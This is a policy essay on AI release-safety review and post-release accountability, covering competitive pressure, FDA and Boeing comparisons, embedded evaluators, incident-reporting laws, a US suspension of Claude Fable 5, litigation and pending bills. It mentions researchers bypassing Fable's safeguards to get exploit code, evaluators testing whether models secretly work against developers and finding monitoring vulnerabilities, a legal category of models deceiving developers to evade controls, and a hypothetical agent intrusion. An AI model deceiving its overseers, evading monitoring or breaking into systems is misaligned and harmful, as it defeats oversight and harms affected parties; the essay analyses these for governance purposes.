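Mythos is the best counterexample to the idea that safety review weakens during commercial success. Anthropic started holding it back months before the July disclosures and continued through its fastest quarter of growth, apparently giving up part of its lead. But Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment in the month it started holding Mythos back. A company can evidently loosen its written promises and still give up an advantage for safety, so a check needs to examine both its documents and its decisions.

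The six-week delay announced on 30 November is harder to interpret. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier in a record $81 billion offering. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though it suggests they did not regard it as a serious loss. Before the listing, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

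### Evidence from drugs and aircraft

Drug approvals are a better test because there are more of them and the deadlines are public. Since 1993 the FDA has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning.

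The interval is wide because there were few withdrawals, and FDA officials later disputed some of the data. The study of 222 drugs described earlier found a smaller difference in the same direction. Difficult drugs may also take reviewers longer and so reach the deadline more often. If so, haste would explain only part of the pattern.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing models released just before a rival's launch with other models. If 20% of ordinary releases and 40% of rushed ones later had a serious problem, a study would need about 80 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, which is more major releases than any single developer has made.

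The Boeing 737 MAX shows how several pressures can combine. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, after Airbus had begun winning orders for a more efficient rival. A new control system could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, 39% of the employees in this role who responded to a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure.

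After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the system. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and together they killed 346 people. The survey is the most useful part of this case for AI companies because it recorded the pressure on reviewers two years before the first crash. An AI developer could ask its own reviewers about such pressure before every major release and give the answers to its board.

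### Remedies for each cause

Overconfidence is the easiest problem to correct. When a company calculates its rate of known harms, it can count only exposure old enough for harms to have surfaced, instead of all users. It can also set the trigger for a review before release, when it has no record of success to make it complacent. A shortage of reviewers calls for a limit on releases. If the company decides in advance how many person-days of review a major release needs, then as the product line grows, releases will wait longer for review instead of getting shorter reviews.

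Competition is harder for one company to deal with alone. Qi finds that a minimum safety standard for all developers works best, because nobody can win by releasing earlier than the standard allows. But someone has to define that standard, and Qi notes that the European Union's technical standards have been delayed repeatedly. A tax on harm would help less, because companies would take the damage into account but still benefit from releasing first.

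Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would backfire, because companies would finish sooner, with a worse model. This is doubtful because, with the paper's payoffs, the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits in the same proportion, so neither has a reason to finish earlier. In the example with a 60% share, a two-month wait would move the first release from 3.8 months to 5.8. Users would benefit if the company spent those two months testing and repairing the model.

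Voluntary promises can work if rivals can see whether a company keeps them. In the same example, two companies that both wait until month 12 earn 0.29 each on Qi's scale. If one releases slightly earlier, it earns 0.35, but if its rival then races on every later model, each earns 0.23 from then on. Breaking the promise gains the company 0.06 once and loses it 0.06 on every later model. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice if the company gives each future model at least 50% of the weight of the one before. If the rival notices only after three models, that minimum rises to 79%.

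People can see at once that a company launched early, but they may not learn for a long time that it skipped safety work. This is one reason Anthropic, in Axios' account of its pauses, asked for an industry-wide slowdown that others can verify. It is also a good reason to let outsiders work inside the companies.

### Embedded outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI had tried a small pilot that summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot's terms, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's. In November OpenAI announced four assessors. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, appear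 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One person each, three weeks | Escorted on site, using OpenAI's devices | A broad summary only, with redactions they could not disclose |
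| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Six people, four months | Free to talk only to pre-approved employees | Possible redactions; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

These arrangements are an improvement on testing from outside. The pilot found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. METR has also published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet.

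OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Internal reviewers who feel overruled are most likely to say so in those conversations or messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

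The companies also choose their assessors, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. None of the published terms let assessors stop a release. According to ITPro, the four assessors at OpenAI will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, how training runs behave, and how well monitoring and alignment tests work. No assessor has been assigned to check whether executives overrule safety staff or whether ChatGPT slowly harms its users.

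Assessors could check whether review is weakening without seeing any customer data or model architecture. For each major release, they would need the start and end dates for testing the final version, the number of people who worked on the review, and a list of unresolved objections and who overruled each one. Publishing the dates and staff numbers would reveal few trade secrets. After five or six releases, outsiders could see whether the time and staff for each review were shrinking as revenue grew.

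## What regulators and courts require after release

Governments and courts can sometimes make an AI company change a released model, whereas outside assessors can criticise the release but not force a change. The European Union and California already require developers to report certain harms after release, and New York will do so from January 2027. Most harms that emerge slowly fall outside these rules and reach a regulator or a judge only after someone complains or sues.

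### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from the general-purpose models that many systems run on. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, must monitor them after release under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition excludes near misses.

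The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures. While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. AI companies often fix a fault by replacing the model, so this rule could preserve evidence that they would otherwise destroy.

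In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, but they probably bind almost nobody yet because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

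Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, under Article 55, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 55 requires only that they report without undue delay, but a voluntary Code of Practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also explicitly counts harm to mental health.

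Both sets of rules require companies to collect evidence after release, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither specifies how to analyse it. A company could therefore comply while dividing the number of known harms by its total number of users, which makes a growing product look safer than it is.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

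- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe

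New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopts California's definition.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
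| Who reports | Providers of the systems | Developers of the models | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What counts | Serious harm that has happened | The same, plus serious security breaches under the Code | Catastrophes, some injuries, dangerous deception | As in California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
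| Who sees the report | National authority or AI Office | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Powers | Corrections, withdrawal, fines | Restrictions, withdrawal, fines | Court penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Court penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

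The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that European regulators can take a product off the market, whereas the two American laws let the states punish a company for failing to report but do not let them order it to withdraw a model. The July amendment also gave the AI Office more power over companies that build both a model and the system running on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can inspect their premises, make them retain data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply.

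None of these laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports, so a family or a rival developer might learn nothing from an incident that a company properly reported.

### An intrusion and a slow harm

Suppose an AI agent enters a retailer's servers on a Saturday and copies customer records. Its developer learns of this on Monday, and nobody is hurt. Suppose also that another developer follows a group of chatbot users and finds after 14 months that 1 in 10,000 has become severely dependent on the chatbot.

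| Rules | Intrusion by an agent | Slow rise in dependence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No report, unless the agent was doing high-risk work | No report, because a general chatbot is not normally high-risk |
| EU, most capable models | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Report within 15 days if the developer suspects serious harm to someone's health |
| California and New York | No report, unless the agent deceived its developer and raised the risk of a catastrophe | No report |
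| EU data protection law | The retailer reports the stolen data within 72 hours | No report |

The intrusion triggers clearer duties, but they start only when a company learns what happened. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, and disclosed it in September. A five-day deadline would have brought the disclosure forward by a few weeks at most, and would not have shortened the six months or more before the discovery.

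Dependence is hard to fit into any of these definitions. If the chatbot has 100 million users, the study implies about 10,000 injuries, but the developer may be unable to identify most of the injured people. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether harm from one model to many people counts as one incident or thousands. A death is easier to classify, and under the Code a developer would have to report it within 10 days of suspecting that its model had contributed.

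California's SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, partly fills the gap. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This count tracks the use of a safeguard, so it is a poor measure of how many people the chatbots harmed.

### Recorded incidents compared with the rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tested how often public records of AI failures show the kind of monitoring and reporting that regulators want. They started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and malicious misuse. They then used a program to search the reports for keywords and other signs of compliance with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and a voluntary risk framework from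 the US standards agency NIST.

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting of serious incidents, as in Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it would cover |
| Recall, suspension or shutdown | Present in 57.5% |
| Compliance with the GDPR | Impossible to judge in 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covers |

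Article 72 did not apply during most of the period, and many of the systems would not be high-risk, so these figures do not show that 77.1% of the companies broke the law. News reports also rarely describe a company's internal monitoring, and Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet checked their automated coding against experts' judgements. The finding on withdrawals is probably more reliable, since a shutdown is usually public. Most withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure.

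Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 21 (87.5%) at least partly met the Article 72 standard, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective single improvement. But they used how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance, so much of the difference follows from the definition. Companies that monitor well may also fix many problems before journalists hear of them, which would keep those successes out of the database.

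### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government has gone further than any of these reporting laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

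Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

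If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm. The government should count only the damage that attackers could not do with other available models. If suspending the model cost users and the company $500 million, and a serious bypass would cause $10 billion of such damage, the suspension would be worthwhile if the chance of that bypass were above 5%. Here, the added damage was apparently close to zero. However, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, because the Commerce Department acted through a private letter.

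On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

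A government can evidently take a model away from its users within hours, even when the company disagrees. Voluntary release standards do not let a government overrule a company. But the government issued this order without first publishing a test that Anthropic could have met. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to AI models at all. Under the EU's amended Act, by comparison, the AI Office must give a company its preliminary findings before formally finding a violation, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

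Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. It has an obvious commercial interest in this, and Bove notes that it was planning to sell shares under the threat of another shutdown. Its argument is still good, because a developer cannot build the conditions for withdrawal into its release standard if it does not know them. Export controls also depend on foreign access and national security, so they would work poorly against a chatbot that slowly harms its users.

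### Investigations and suits by governments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate harms that surface long after release under ordinary consumer law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

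The FTC can act against deceptive practices, such as misleading safety claims, and against unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A slow harm could count as unfair, since users can hardly avoid a danger that nobody has told them about. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules, but it can seek an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and then penalties if the company breaks it.

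The rule against deception gives published safety frameworks some legal force. If a company promises to test every model for emotional reliance and then fails to test one, a regulator may be able to treat the promise as misleading. A company that promised nothing is safer from this charge, so the rule may encourage companies to keep their commitments vague. The rule against unfair practices partly offsets this incentive because it applies whether or not a company made a promise.

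Florida and at least nine other states have brought similar cases against OpenAI. A state that alleges deception generally has to show that the company misled consumers, not that its chatbot caused a particular death. Penalties can also grow with the number of people misled. A penalty of $1,000 for each of a million users would total $1 billion, even if nobody could say how many had been injured.

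### What the courts must decide about chatbot deaths

Families who sue over a death have to prove more. Much depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a service, or that its replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar suit proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind California's courts, where most of the families are suing.

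If ChatGPT is a product, California law offers two main ways to show that its design is defective. A plaintiff can argue that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. It would then need evidence about harm across all its users, which a good release review also needs.

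The courts must also decide what OpenAI could have foreseen. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, and so found that the defendant did not legally cause the death. OpenAI also argues that the teenager Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. But misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably expect does not usually excuse a dangerous design. OpenAI had discussed users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o in the model's system card eight months before Raine died.

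The date a company learned of a danger matters most in claims that it should have warned people. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were known, or that scientists could have known, when it supplied the product. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, so it can hardly claim it didn't know of the risk in a case about later use, such as that of Mathias Habib, who died six months afterwards.

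This rule can discourage a company from measuring harm, because the results can be used against it in court. The words "could have known" limit the advantage of not looking, but if the company ran no study, a plaintiff has to show what one would have found. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to run such studies.

A new EU product-liability directive may soon make claims easier for European plaintiffs. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological injury. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective in some technically complex cases, and to order companies to disclose evidence.

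### Liability compared with prior approval

Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards can work better than restricting a technology beforehand, because a restriction also limits what people can learn from using it. Under liability, a company can release the technology but has to take the damage into account.

In the earlier example of a staged release, the chance of harm was 30%, and a company that counted only a quarter of the damage expected to gain $7 per user from a full release. If the company had to pay for all the damage and could charge users for the full benefit, it would expect to lose money on a full release and would choose a limited trial without a regulator ordering one.

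A company facing liability can also act on what it knows. If its private tests show that the real chance of harm is only 10%, the expected value of a full release is $6 per user, and a company liable for all damage will go ahead. A regulator who still believed the chance was 30% might block a good product.

Long lags weaken this argument because the company pays for only part of the damage. Suppose that enough evidence survives for half the victims to prove their cases, that 60% of those sue in time, and that the company can pay 80% of what it owes. It then pays for 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the damage. Its expected gain from a full release is back to about $7 per user, close to what it would be without liability.

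Evidence can disappear before an injury appears. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which helps it study attempts to get around the safeguards. If a company deleted all conversations after 30 days and an injury took a year to appear, the records of the first 11 months would be gone. The company may also have retired the model by then, so nobody outside the company could test how the model would have replied.

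Time limits can rule out a lawsuit or penalty before anyone understands the harm. Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury or death. The period can start later if they had no reason to suspect the cause, but they may then have to argue about when they should have suspected it. The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty, counted from the violation or, if the violation is continuing, from the day it ends. In the study of new drugs described earlier, a quarter of the first safety actions came more than six years after approval. The new EU directive allows up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge.

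Some damage is also too large for a company to pay for. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 1 in 10,000 suffers an injury worth $1 million, the company owes $10 billion. A developer worth hundreds of billions might survive that, but a small one would go bankrupt. If a company with $20 billion risks causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, it can pay at most 2% of the damages, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help cover the smaller sums.

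Proving the cause is also hard. In the earlier example, a chatbot causes a third of a group's suicides. A court that requires each family to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death could reject every claim, and the company would then pay nothing.

Prior approval avoids these problems only for harms that tests can reveal. Before release, a regulator has no more evidence than the company does of a harm that takes a year to appear. Approval is therefore most useful for catastrophes and open weights, where compensating victims or withdrawing the model would come too late. For slow harms, it is better to keep liability and make it effective by requiring developers to retain evidence, track some of their users over time and carry insurance.

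### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on a release decision |
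|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The company still sets its own standard, but the government can block the result |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | The company has to convince a regulator as well as its own executives |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Reviewers have an outside witness, and a break-in becomes more expensive |

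Any of these would give the government a firmer legal basis for an action like the one against Fable 5. They would also give companies a reason to finish their safety evidence earlier, since a late report could delay a release. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to use its safety report to convince someone who gains nothing from the launch. That would address competitive pressure more directly than a voluntary promise, as long as the regulator had enough staff to avoid causing delays.

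The proposals fit sudden harms better than slow ones. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover the retailer in the earlier example, because the retailer is a third party. A user who became dependent on a chatbot is not a third party in the ordinary sense, and would probably still have to rely on existing law. A regulator that approved the chatbot before release would not detect the dependence unless it could also require follow-up studies and reopen its decision when the results arrived.

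The SAFE AI Act would also take time to matter, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.
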